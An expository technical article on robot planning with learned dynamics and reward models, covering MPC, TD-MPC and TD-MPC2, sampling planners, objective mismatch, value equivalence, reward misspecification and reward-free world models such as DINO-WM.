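# Planning robot actions with a learned reward and a learned dynamics model

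## How a robot plans with a learned dynamics model and a learned reward

In robot control, planning means choosing an action by predicting what several possible actions would lead to and comparing the results. A planner therefore needs a predictor, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, and a score, which rates how well a state or an action serves the task. Engineers have traditionally written both by hand, the predictor from the equations of mechanics and the score as a formula, such as the distance to a target plus a penalty for effort. That becomes hard when the robot works from camera images, or presses against things whose mechanics nobody can write down accurately. Researchers then train neural networks on data instead. The trained predictor is a *dynamics model* and the trained score is a *reward model*. (Control engineers often speak of a cost, which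 is a reward with the sign reversed.)

Robots that plan this way usually use *model-predictive control* (MPC), in which the controller plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, takes a new measurement and plans again. The lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describe MPC as an architecture that leaves the choice of solver open. With learned models, the solver usually proposes many action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and searches again near the good ones.

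### One planning cycle

TD-MPC has all the usual parts. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) tests it on simulated walking bodies and robot arms. At every time step, the TD-MPC controller does the following.

1. **Encode.** A network called the encoder turns the latest observation (body measurements, or three stacked camera frames) into a vector, the *latent state*.
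2. **Sample.** The planner draws 512 candidate action sequences, each five steps long, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that has its own mean and spread for each step. A learned policy, which is a network that maps a state straight to an action, contributes about 5% more.
3. **Roll out.** The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the candidate's first action. It then takes its own prediction as the input for the second action, and so on to the end, so an early mistake can grow along the way (*compounding error*).
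4. **Score.** The reward model rates each predicted step, and the planner adds up the ratings.
5. **Add a terminal value.** Another network estimates all the reward that would follow the last predicted state.
6. **Refit.** The planner keeps the 64 best candidates, moves the sampling distribution towards them and returns to step 2. It makes six such rounds on most tasks and twelve on the humanoid.
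7. **Act.** The robot executes the first action only, and the cycle starts again from a new observation.

Predicting five steps for each of 512 candidates over six rounds takes more than 15,000 predicted steps for each action the robot takes, which is a good reason to predict latent states instead of images. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes PlaNet, an earlier system. Its reward model was trained to predict reward directly from the latent state, so the planner could compare thousands of action sequences without generating images.

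The number of candidate action sequences also determines whether the robot can plan in real time. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) compares planners with a budget of 10,000 samples to planners with a budget of 366. Its improved sampler needed 2.7 to 21.9 times fewer samples to reach 90% of the best baseline's performance, and it ran in real time with PlaNet's learned models.

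Some planners save work by reusing the previous plan. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) starts each search from the part of that plan the robot has not yet executed. PlaNet discards the previous plan at every step, because a search that starts from it can get stuck near a mediocre solution. TD-MPC keeps the previous plan's mean, shifted by one step, but makes the spread wide again.

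*Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) gives the standard reason for replanning after every real step, which is to account for the model's prediction errors and take in feedback from the environment. Replanning only partly solves the problem. Lee points out that it doesn't correct the model, so a persistent load missing from the model can push the real motion off the predicted one at every cycle.

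### The objective

Steps 3 to 5 compute one number for each candidate, and the planner looks for the sequence that makes this number as large as possible:

$$G(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts steps from the present, and the *planning horizon* $H$ is the number of steps the planner predicts. The action at step $t$ is $a_t$. The state $\hat s_0$ is the encoded current observation, and the dynamics model $\hat f$ predicts the later states $\hat s_t$. The reward model is $\hat r$, and the terminal value is $\hat V$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A hat marks a trained network or its output.

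The horizon is often very short. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) use the same objective with a default horizon of $H = 3$. They trained their controller entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real KUKA arm to fit a wrench around a nut.

In TD-MPC every learned part draws on the same data, a growing log of the robot's own experience. Each entry holds an observation, the action taken, the reward received and the next observation. Training pushes three errors down together:

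- For the dynamics model, the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the observation that really came next.
- For the reward model, the squared difference between the predicted reward and the logged one.
- For the value network, the squared difference between its estimate and a target made of the logged reward plus $\gamma$ times a slowly updated copy's estimate for the next state. The value network thus learns partly from its own later guesses. (TD-MPC's version takes the action as an input too, which changes nothing here.)

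The reward model lets the planner score predicted states. The log contains rewards only for what has already happened. The simulator's reward formula may need a value such as a block's position, but a predicted latent state is a list of numbers with no labelled entry for that position.

The data also depend on the planner. PlaNet begins with a few episodes of random actions, trains its models on them, plans with those partly trained models to collect another episode, and repeats. Its models are therefore trained mostly on situations that its own planning has led to, and may predict poorly in others.

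### Why add a terminal value

PlaNet has no value network and sums the predicted rewards only up to the horizon. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) treats such a planner as the special case $\hat V = 0$, in which the planner ignores any rewards after the horizon.

A small calculation in Lee's notes shows that planning over a short horizon without a terminal cost can fail even when the model is perfect. The system's state is a single number $x$, which a control input $u$ changes to $ax + u$ at the next step, where $a$ is greater than 1. The cost is $\tfrac12 qx^2 + \tfrac12 ru^2$, with $q$ and $r$ positive, and the controller plans one step ahead. The input cannot change the current $x$, so $u = 0$ minimizes the cost. The controller makes that choice at every step, and $x$ grows without limit. With a terminal cost $\tfrac12 s(ax+u)^2$ on the next state,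 the best input becomes $u = -\frac{as}{r+s}x$ and the next state becomes $\frac{ar}{r+s}x$, which shrinks towards zero exactly when $s > r(a-1)$. With $a = 1.2$ and $r = 1$, any $s$ above 0.2 is enough.

Hansen and colleagues report something similar on larger problems. They gave one planner the true simulator instead of a learned model, with a horizon of ten steps and no learned networks. It did well on locomotion, where reward arrives at every step, and failed on tasks with sparse rewards. The short horizon may not be the whole explanation, because they also had to limit the search to 200 candidates and four rounds to reduce computation. But a planner that finds no reward within ten steps has no basis for choosing one candidate over another.

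### A gripper and a block

Suppose a gripper has to push a block to a mark 8 cm away, along a table with a raised rail on one side. The reward for each step is the number of centimetres by which the block gets closer to the mark. The planner uses $H = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ and has sampled three candidates. In A, the gripper pushes hard from where it is, slightly off the block's centre. In B, it first moves 3 cm sideways to get squarely behind the block, then pushes twice. In C, it pushes from the same place as in A, but gently. The numbers are invented for illustration.

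| Candidate | $\hat r$ at steps 0, 1, 2 | Discounted sum | $\hat V(\hat s_3)$ | Total $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push hard, off centre | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 3.85 | 0.5 | 4.21 |
| B: move sideways, then push | 0, 2, 2 | 3.42 | 3.8 | 6.19 |
| C: push gently, off centre | 1, 1, 1 | 2.71 | 3.0 | 4.90 |

For B the total is $0 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.729 \times 3.8 = 6.19$. Without the terminal value, A would rank first because it earns its reward soonest. But A's off-centre push turns the block and wedges it against the rail, and the value network, trained on cases where blocks got stuck there, predicts little further progress. B earns no reward in its first step but leaves the block free.

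The ranking depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the table. If the reward model overrated A's first push by 2 points, A would total 6.21 and rank first. A planner that searches thousands of candidates will tend to find such errors, which is called *exploitation* of the model.

### Refitting the samples

The simplest planner would stop here and execute the first action of B. This method, called random shooting, scales poorly because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input (Honda, 2025, *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*). Most planners therefore use the scores to decide where to sample next.

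The *cross-entropy method* keeps the $K$ best candidates and discards the rest. The planner sets the new mean and spread at each step to those of the kept candidates, then samples again. If the kept candidates happen to lie close together, the spread can collapse before the search has found a good candidate, so implementations often enforce a minimum spread.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) lets every candidate count in proportion to an exponential of its score. In its simplest form, with $G_i$ for the total of candidate $i$ and $a_t^{(i)}$ for its action at step $t$:

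$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\lambda)}, \qquad \mu_t \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\, a_t^{(i)}$$

The new mean is $\mu_t$, and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best-scoring candidate. Lee's full derivation also adjusts each score for where the planner centred its samples, a term that is easy to omit in informal implementations. TD-MPC combines the two methods by keeping only the best 64 candidates and then weighting them exponentially.

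The methods give different answers for the block. The sideways movement in the first step is 3 cm in B and zero in A and C. The cross-entropy method with $K = 2$ keeps B and C and moves the mean to 1.5 cm. MPPI with $\lambda = 1$ gives B, C and A weights of 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, for a mean of 2.1 cm. With $\lambda = 0.25$, nearly all the weight falls on B and the mean is 2.98 cm. A sideways move of 1.5 cm is a poor plan because it leaves the gripper neither behind the block nor pushing it. Averaging two workable plans can produce one that does not work, so Lee has the planner roll out and check the averaged plan before the robot acts on it. Further rounds of sampling usually help too, because candidates near 3 cm keep scoring better.

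### Where a learned reward comes from

Some planners learn the dynamics and leave the score to a person. Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TACTIC*, control an arm that turns over a life-size manikin, and their planner rates each candidate with objectives that they defined over predicted proximity and contact force. Where the reward does come from data, the data are usually of one of these kinds:

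- **Logged rewards.** A simulator, a sensor or a formula attaches a number to each step the robot takes, and the reward model learns to predict that number, as in PlaNet and TD-MPC.
- **Demonstrations.** People perform the task, and a learning algorithm looks for a reward under which their behaviour comes out as close to the best available.
- **Comparisons.** People watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred clip the higher total.
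- **Goal images.** A person supplies a picture of the finished task, and the planner rates a predicted state by how close it comes to that picture, usually in latent space.

The last kind often needs no separate reward network. The planner in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method to minimize $\tfrac12\lVert z_H - z^*\rVert^2$, half the squared distance between the final predicted latent state $z_H$ and the goal's latent state $z^*$. In the notation above, every $\hat r$ is zero and $\hat V$ is the negative of this quantity.

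Comparisons need a rule that connects choices to numbers. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of predicted rewards over a clip $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_A)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_A) + \exp \hat R(\tau_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(\hat R(\tau_B) - \hat R(\tau_A)\big)}$$

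Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and equal totals give one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between totals, so adding the same constant to every clip's total does not change the probabilities. It also assumes that people choose at random with exactly these probabilities, making mistakes more often when the totals are closer. This assumption fails when judges all overlook the same thing.

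### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

A reward model trained on logged rewards can be *inaccurate*. For every state there is a right answer, the number that the simulator or formula would have given, and the model misses it by some amount. An engineer can measure the miss by setting aside part of the log and comparing. More data from the right places makes it smaller. The main catch is that the planner may visit states unlike any in the log, where a good test result means little. (The formula behind the log may itself be a bad description of the task, but then the fault was there before any learning took place.)

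A reward inferred from demonstrations, comparisons or goal images can be inaccurate in the same way. It can also be accurate about its data and still miss what people want. Suppose judges compare clips of the gripper filmed from above, which show where the block ends up but not how hard the gripper presses. A reward model could predict every one of their choices, even on new clips, and still rate a push that cracks the block as highly as a gentle one. More comparisons from the same camera or a larger network would not help. Demonstrations leave similar gaps. If everyone demonstrates on an empty table, a reward that penalises knocking over a glass and one that ignores glasses explain the behaviour equally well.

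Goal images are the easiest case to check because the score is a known formula. Candidates A and B in the table both leave the block 4 cm from the mark, so a planner that scored only the remaining distance would rate them equal, although one block is stuck and the other is free. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) documents such a failure in a trained system. Its test changes only the score and keeps the trained model, the controller and the evaluation tasks fixed, so any improvement has to come from the score. In one example, a wall with a doorway separates the robot from its goal. With plain latent distance as the score, the robot stops near the wall, close to the goal by that measure but unable to reach it. It goes through the doorway and reaches the goal when the score accounts for how states follow one another in time. The latent state had contained the information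 the task needed and the planner had computed the distance correctly, so the failure came from using distance as the score.

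## The first view: learn reward, value and dynamics together in one latent space

A planner like TD-MPC uses predicted states only to compute rewards and a terminal value, so a detail of the scene that never affects those numbers cannot affect the choice of action. Researchers who hold the first view conclude that reward should determine what the latent state contains, so they train the encoder, the dynamics model and the reward model together, usually with a value network. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze with a television in it. A model that only has to predict reward can ignore what is on the television, while a model that has to predict the whole view cannot.

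### Better predictions, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate dynamics model does not always give better control. Predicting the television may therefore be worse than wasteful. Standard training picks the dynamics model that makes the recorded transitions most probable, but the planner then uses that model to maximize reward, which played no part in the training. Lambert and colleagues call this *objective mismatch*.

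They trained 1,000 models for cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 2,400 for half-cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner). They then compared each model's likelihood (the probability it assigned to a set of real transitions) with the reward a planner earned using that model. The models predicted only the next state, so a badly learned reward cannot explain the results. Planners tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models when the transitions came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the transitions were spread over the whole state space. That makes sense if the planner mostly stays near good trajectories, because accuracy elsewhere would then help it little.

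Lambert and colleagues then built a cartpole model that predicted well but led to poor control. They started from a model that earned a reward of 176 and searched automatically for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model predicted the validation data slightly better, but its reward fell to 98 over five trials. The two models led to similar planned controls except at one moment, when a small difference changed the outcome. The experiment shows that a model with a good validation score can still control badly. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they were deliberately searching for one.

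Their remedy was to give transitions closer to the optimal trajectory more weight in training. On cartpole, this helped most when data were scarce. However, the method requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance, and a model trained too close to that trajectory performed worse at control because it could not handle small deviations. Three years later, in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the remedies proposed since then and still considered the question of how best to learn the model unresolved.

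### Value equivalence

If accuracy matters only where it affects reward, it should be possible to say exactly which errors are harmless. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the *Bellman update*, the basic step of planning with values. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the update is

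$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. They do not have to predict the same next state.

Suppose a block has only two states, with its printed label facing the camera or facing away. The only action is a twist that always leaves the label facing away. A learned model wrongly predicts that the twist always leaves the label facing the camera. If the robot only has to keep the block in the right place, both states have the same value, say 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true model and the wrong model both give an update of $r + 4.5$, so the error does no harm. Suppose the robot also has a second task, reading the label, for which the value is 10 when the label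 faces the camera and 0 when it faces away. For this task, the true update is $r$, but the wrong model gives $r + 9$. A planner using the wrong model would therefore rate the twist highly, even though it turns the label away from the camera.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Take a world with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and known rewards. If the model has to be equivalent for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the number of quantities in its transition table that remain free is at most

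$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

For the block, $|S| = 2$ and $|A| = m = 1$. The first task leaves two numbers free, the probability of ending up label-forward from each of the two states. Adding the second task fixes both, so only the true model remains. A model can therefore leave things out when it is used for few tasks, but each new task may reduce how much it can leave out.

The experiments used small problems, including cartpole and moving through four connected rooms. The models were deliberately limited in complexity and trained for either value equivalence or likelihood. Training for value equivalence generally gave better control, especially when the limits were tight.

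Equivalence is harder to achieve when the planner searches thousands of action sequences, because the model has to be equivalent for every sequence the search might try, including ones that nobody would choose and that are therefore missing from the log. The value function also changes as the robot learns.

### Learning the latent state from reward alone

Havens and colleagues built the purest version of the first view. Their system has an encoder, a dynamics model and a reward model, and trains all three on a single objective. It encodes a recorded observation, applies the next $H$ recorded actions through the dynamics model and predicts the reward at each step. The loss is the average squared error of those predictions, after discounting:

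$$\mathcal L_H = \frac1H \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(\gamma^t r_t - \gamma^t\, \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t)\big)^2 .$$

The system never reconstructs an observation, and no loss compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual next observation. Latent states can therefore take any form that yields the right rewards.

They also prove that if $\mathcal L_H$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ for every possible sequence of $H$ steps, the plan with the highest predicted total discounted reward cannot be much worse than the best plan, because every plan's predicted total is close to its true total. They put the greatest possible shortfall at $2\varepsilon\sqrt H$, but the proof wrongly replaces the sum of the errors with the square root of the sum of their squares, which can be smaller. If every discounted reward is off by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the total is off by $H\varepsilon$. The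 planner may overrate its chosen plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so the bound should be $2H\varepsilon$. For $H = 12$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 2.4 instead of 0.69. The guarantee still holds with the larger bound, but it is demanding because it requires good predictions for every possible sequence, while training only measures errors on recorded ones.

Havens and colleagues tested whether the latent state leaves out distractions by showing the system several pendulums and rewarding it for swinging up only one, while the others moved at random. The models were trained on 20,000 recorded steps and then used for planning with the cross-entropy method. One comparison system learned its latent state by predicting the full state and had a separately trained reward model. Another, DeepMDP, was trained to predict the reward and latent state only one step ahead.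 Soft actor-critic (SAC), the third, learns a policy without a dynamics model and was trained on a million steps. The table gives average returns, where closer to zero is better.

| Pendulums shown | Reward prediction | State prediction | DeepMDP | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −138 | −138 | −374 | −145 |
| 2 | −164 | −452 | −373 | −150 |
| 5 | −166 | −858 | −665 | −152 |
| 15 | −185 | −922 | −579 | −158 |

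Predicting reward had no advantage over predicting the state with one pendulum, but was already much better with two. However, the test favours the reward model because the latent state always had three numbers, exactly enough for one pendulum's sine, cosine and speed but far too few for fifteen pendulums. A larger latent state might have let the state-prediction model perform well, but would have required more computation.

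A second test used simulated cheetahs and let the system keep collecting data. After 500 episodes, it scored 503 with one cheetah in view and 501 with five. SAC needed about 3,000 episodes to reach that level with one cheetah. SAC eventually reached 590, compared with 570 for the reward model after 1,000 episodes.

### How TD-MPC trains its models

TD-MPC keeps the idea of predicting reward several steps ahead and adds two things, a value network and a loss on the latent states themselves. Training starts from a stretch of the log. The encoder $h$ turns only the first observation into a latent state $\hat s_0$, and the dynamics model predicts the rest. With $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, the training loss is

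$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lambda^t \Big[\, c_1\big(\hat r(\hat s_t,a_t) - r_t\big)^2 + c_2\big(\hat Q(\hat s_t,a_t) - y_t\big)^2 + c_3\big\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t,a_t) - \bar h(o_{t+1})\big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

The terms in the bracket are the reward, value and *consistency* losses. $\hat Q$ is the value network, $y_t$ is its training target, and $\bar h$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The usual weights are $c_1 = 0.5$, $c_2 = 0.1$ and $c_3 = 2$.

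Training backpropagates the error from each loss term through the whole rollout. If the reward prediction at the fourth step is wrong, training adjusts the reward model, the dynamics model that produced the fourth latent state and the encoder that produced the first, so reward shapes the latent state.

The reward model trains on predicted latent states because, during planning, every state after the first comes from the dynamics model. Suppose the dynamics model regularly predicts that a block stops 1 cm short after a hard push, so that the gripper still seems to touch it. A reward model trained only on encoded observations would predict a reward for the next push, as if it moved the block, although the gripper would actually miss it. TD-MPC trains its reward model on the mistaken prediction together with the logged reward, which is zero, so the model can learn to predict no reward there.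 The dynamics model learns from the same error. But this works only for mistakes that occur along logged action sequences. If the planner proposes a push unlike any in the log, neither model has been trained to correct for it.

The factor $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the five steps of a rollout have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Some reduction is reasonable because errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones. The planner, however, discounts by only 0.99 per step, so it gives the fifth reward 96% of the weight of the first. It therefore relies heavily on later predictions, whose errors had little weight in training.

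The consistency loss departs from the pure version of this view. Havens and colleagues left it out because planning does not strictly need it and because they suspected that it can trap training in a poor solution. When Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC on 15 simulated tasks, training on reward and value alone did worse than training with the consistency loss as well. Adding a state-reconstruction loss instead also helped, but the consistency loss gave the most reliable results. Reward provides only one number per step to learn from, while comparing latent states provides many. The consistency loss could not be used alone, because an encoder that gave every observation the same vector would satisfy it perfectly.

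DeepMDP also used a latent loss, and it did badly on the pendulums. Its other weakness was that it trained only one step ahead. TD-MPC succeeded with a latent loss over several steps, which suggests that one-step training was a bigger problem for DeepMDP than the latent loss. Other differences between the two systems could also explain their results.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC on 92 simulated tasks, and it matched or beat the comparison methods on most of them. It was the first documented system to solve the DeepMind Control Suite's dog tasks, in which each action has 38 numbers. It solved a simpler walking task in about half an hour on one graphics card, while Sikchi and colleagues' planner, which learns its dynamics by predicting states, took 7.7 hours.

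### What TD-MPC2 changed

TD-MPC trained its reward model with a squared loss, which grows with the size of the rewards. A 10% error on a reward of 1 adds 0.01 to the loss, and a 10% error on a reward of 100 adds 100. Weights that balance the three losses on one task can therefore be useless on another, and training became unstable on tasks with large rewards. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made reward prediction a classification problem. Its reward model compresses rewards onto a logarithmic scale, divides the scale into bins and predicts a probability for each bin, so the size of the loss no longer depends on the size of the rewards. The value network predicts values the same way.

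TD-MPC did not limit how large the numbers in its latent state could get, and on some tasks, including one as simple as making a two-legged walker stand, the training corrections grew until learning failed. TD-MPC2 divides the latent state into groups and rescales each group so that its entries are positive and add up to one. It also uses five value networks instead of two. Each training target uses the lower estimate of two networks picked at random, which counteracts the tendency of learned values to be too high.

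With these changes, TD-MPC2 could use the same settings for 104 tasks, whereas TD-MPC needed tuning for individual tasks. It did better overall than TD-MPC, SAC and DreamerV3, a system that trains a policy inside a learned model. The gap was widest on hard tasks. In one, a simulated arm has to pick up any of 74 household objects, and TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time while the other methods failed to learn the task. Each result is an average over only three training runs, but the advantage extends to a set of simulated hand tasks on which the system had not been tried before the reported runs.

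### The successors

The 2025 and 2026 successors mostly aim to improve how this kind of model is used to find actions. BMPC (2025) builds on TD-MPC2 by training the policy to imitate the planner, and the planner then starts its search from the improved policy. According to *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), this addresses a weakness of TD-MPC2, whose policy performs much worse than its planner.

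Dream-MPC takes five action sequences from the policy and, in place of the sampling, improves each one by following the gradient of the predicted return through the networks. With a horizon of three, that takes 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, not counting the work of computing gradients, while TD-MPC2 needs 9,216 (512 candidates over six rounds and three steps). Spieler and Behnke tested trained models on 24 simulated tasks. Dream-MPC with a BMPC model and policy had the best overall score, ahead of TD-MPC2, DreamerV3, SAC and BMPC with its usual planner.

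These results suggest that the jointly trained model is accurate enough to guide a very small search, at least when the search starts from a good policy, but they do not show that it is accurate everywhere. Spieler and Behnke cite 2026 work that found TD-MPC2 overestimates values, and their planner subtracts a penalty where the value networks disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based systems for continuous control, and lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

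### What one reward leaves out

A latent state built around one reward may not transfer to other tasks. In the label example, the second task depended on which way the label faced, which the model didn't need to learn for the first task.

Hansen and colleagues tested how well TD-MPC transfers between two very similar tasks. They trained it to make simulated bodies walk, then trained it further to make them run. Starting from the walking model was considerably faster than starting from scratch. Keeping the walking encoder fixed made little difference, but keeping the dynamics model fixed as well slowed learning substantially. This suggests that the dynamics model had specialized in walking, since the laws of motion are the same for both tasks and a model that had learned them in general should have transferred better.

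*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It considers objective mismatch often acceptable for a single task, because the model only has to be good where the robot goes. When the environment changes, the robot goes elsewhere and the mismatch becomes critical.

Supporters of the first view reply that the model should train on many rewards at once. TD-MPC2's largest experiment did this with 80 tasks and 545 million recorded steps. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 for a model with 1 million parameters to 49.5 for 5 million, 68.0 for 48 million and 70.6 for 317 million. Hansen and colleagues expect still larger models to do better, although the last increase in size, more than sixfold, added only 2.6 points.

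They then trained a model on 70 tasks and gave it 20,000 steps of practice on each of ten new ones. It did about twice as well as a model starting from scratch, though the benefit varied between tasks. For each new task, they had picked a similar training task by hand as the starting point, such as "door open" for "door unlock".

This is real transfer, but the model cannot plan for a new reward straight away. Each task has its own learned code, which goes into the encoder and the dynamics model as well as the reward model. The same scene can therefore have a different latent state for each task. A new task needs a new code, and in these experiments it also needed further training of the entire model. The recorded data came from 240 separate TD-MPC2 systems, each trained on a single task with that task's reward. Hansen and colleagues think that broad generalization will probably take several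 orders of magnitude more tasks than are now available.

The theorem on value equivalence partly supports the reply. The model does have to represent more of the world as the number of tasks grows. With enough different tasks, though, the only equivalent model left is the true one, so the model can no longer be simplified in the way that motivated the first view. The view's usefulness therefore depends on how varied the robot's tasks are. A model for a factory arm that always fits the same nut can leave out much more than a model for a household robot.

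### Rare rewards and unequal losses

Reward can shape the latent state only if there is some reward to predict. Suppose a robot gets 1 at the moment it completes a task and 0 at each of the other 499 steps. A reward model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 0.002, but it is useless because it gives every plan the same score.

If the model predicts the reward one step late, it misses the real reward and adds a false one, for a total squared error of 2, while always predicting 0 gives an error of only 1. DreamSmooth (2023) addressed this by training the reward model on rewards smoothed over time. If the smoothing spreads the reward evenly over three steps, a prediction that is one step late has an error of 0.22 and always predicting 0 has an error of 0.33, so training now favours the late prediction.

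Even when rewards are frequent, the other losses can outweigh the reward loss. A world model that also reconstructs camera images may have to predict 21,168 numbers for one colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, but only one number for the reward. Unless someone adjusts the weights on the image and reward losses, training will mostly improve the images. HarmonyDream, also from 2023, adjusts these weights automatically during training to keep the losses in balance.

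TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 avoid the image problem because they do not reconstruct observations, and TD-MPC2's classification loss handles differences in reward size. For rare rewards, they rely largely on the value network, which gradually passes information about a reward back to the states that lead to it. The consistency loss also keeps the dynamics model learning while rewards are absent. But none of this helps until the robot has found a reward. On a sparse-reward task in which a simulated finger must turn an object to a target position, TD-MPC learned more slowly than SAC, and Hansen and colleagues suggested better exploration. Havens and colleagues, whose method has neither a value network nor a consistency loss, left sparse rewards for later work.

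### Rewards that are correct by definition

In all of these experiments the simulator computed the reward, so every logged reward was correct by definition. The results are good evidence that a network can learn such a reward together with the dynamics, and that a planner can use both. They provide little evidence that this works when the reward is inferred from people, because the training signal may then be wrong.

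The first view might make that kind of error harder to repair. The judges who compare clips filmed from above cannot tell how hard the gripper presses, so their choices do not train the reward model to depend on force. If the reward also shapes the latent state, the encoder may drop information about force, even when the robot has a sensor that measures it. If the engineers later notice cracked blocks and add a penalty for pressing hard, a new reward model that takes the old latent state as input may be unable to apply the penalty, because it cannot distinguish a hard push from a gentle one. The engineers would then have to retrain the encoder and the dynamics model too. The consistency loss does not prevent this, because it only trains the dynamics model to predict what the encoder keeps.

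None of the experiments above tested this, and how much information a trained encoder drops is an empirical question. The TD-MPC2 paper suggests that human preferences or the distance to a goal could replace simulator rewards. It describes large-scale training with such rewards as an open problem and lists misspecified rewards among the risks of its approach.

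## The second view: learn the dynamics without reward and attach a score afterwards

Researchers who hold the second view train the dynamics model without any reward and attach a score once they know the robot's task. If the robot cracks blocks, its engineers can penalise hard pushes without changing the dynamics model, as long as the predicted states show how hard a push is.

The main argument for learning the dynamics without reward is that the model can be reused across tasks. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a world model learned alongside a policy becomes accurate only in the states that policy visits, so it needs retraining for each new task, even in the same room. A model trained on a fixed log of varied behaviour can serve many tasks, as long as the log covers the states and actions those tasks involve.

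Leaving out reward also makes more data usable. Failed attempts and aimless play follow the same physics as successful demonstrations, so a dynamics model can learn from all of them. An encoder can learn from ordinary video with no robot in it, but training the dynamics model usually requires a record of the robot's actions, which most video lacks.

A separate score is also easier to check. Engineers can run it on recorded images for which they know the right answer, and replace it if it fails. A distance in centimetres measured by an object tracker is easy to interpret, but it is hard to tell from a distance between two latent states, each with several hundred thousand numbers, why one outcome scored better than another.

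### From predicted images to predicted features

Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine introduced an early version of this approach, visual foresight, in 2017. Their model predicted future camera images for each candidate action sequence. A person marked a point on an object and its goal position, and the planner looked for actions that would move the point there.

DINO-WM predicts image features rather than pixels. The features come from DINOv2, an encoder that Meta pretrained on a large collection of images, which divides an image into patches and describes each patch with a vector. Zhou and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and train a dynamics model to predict the next set of vectors from recent ones and the robot's actions. They plan with the cross-entropy method, scoring action sequences by the squared distance between the predicted vectors and those of a goal image.

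Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on six simulated tasks, training every system without reward. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials, compared with 30% for DreamerV3 and none for TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 also scored zero on the three other tasks measured by success rate. These results show how much TD-MPC2 relies on reward to form its latent state, but not how DINO-WM would compare with TD-MPC2 trained with reward, as its designers intended.

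The pretrained encoder accounts for much of DINO-WM's success. When Zhou and colleagues used a single DINO vector for the whole image instead of one per patch, the success rate on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. The model could be reused in mazes with walls and doors in new places, where its success rate was 82%. After training on four object shapes, however, it had a success rate of only 34% at pushing objects with new shapes.

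*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder and dynamics model together from camera images, without a pretrained encoder. Its training therefore has to prevent the encoder from giving every image the same vector. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained several world models without reward and compared them on five simulated tasks. LeWorldModel succeeded 28.1% of the time on average and DINO-WM 62.3%, although the two were much closer on Push-T (59.4% and 65.6%).

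Song and colleagues' own system, LaLa-World, takes reuse further by training one dynamics model on seven robot and simulation datasets. Actions differ in dimension and meaning across the datasets, so LaLa-World writes each action as a phrase, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and uses a small language model to predict the next latent state. Video captions can replace the action phrases, so the model can also learn from video without recorded actions.

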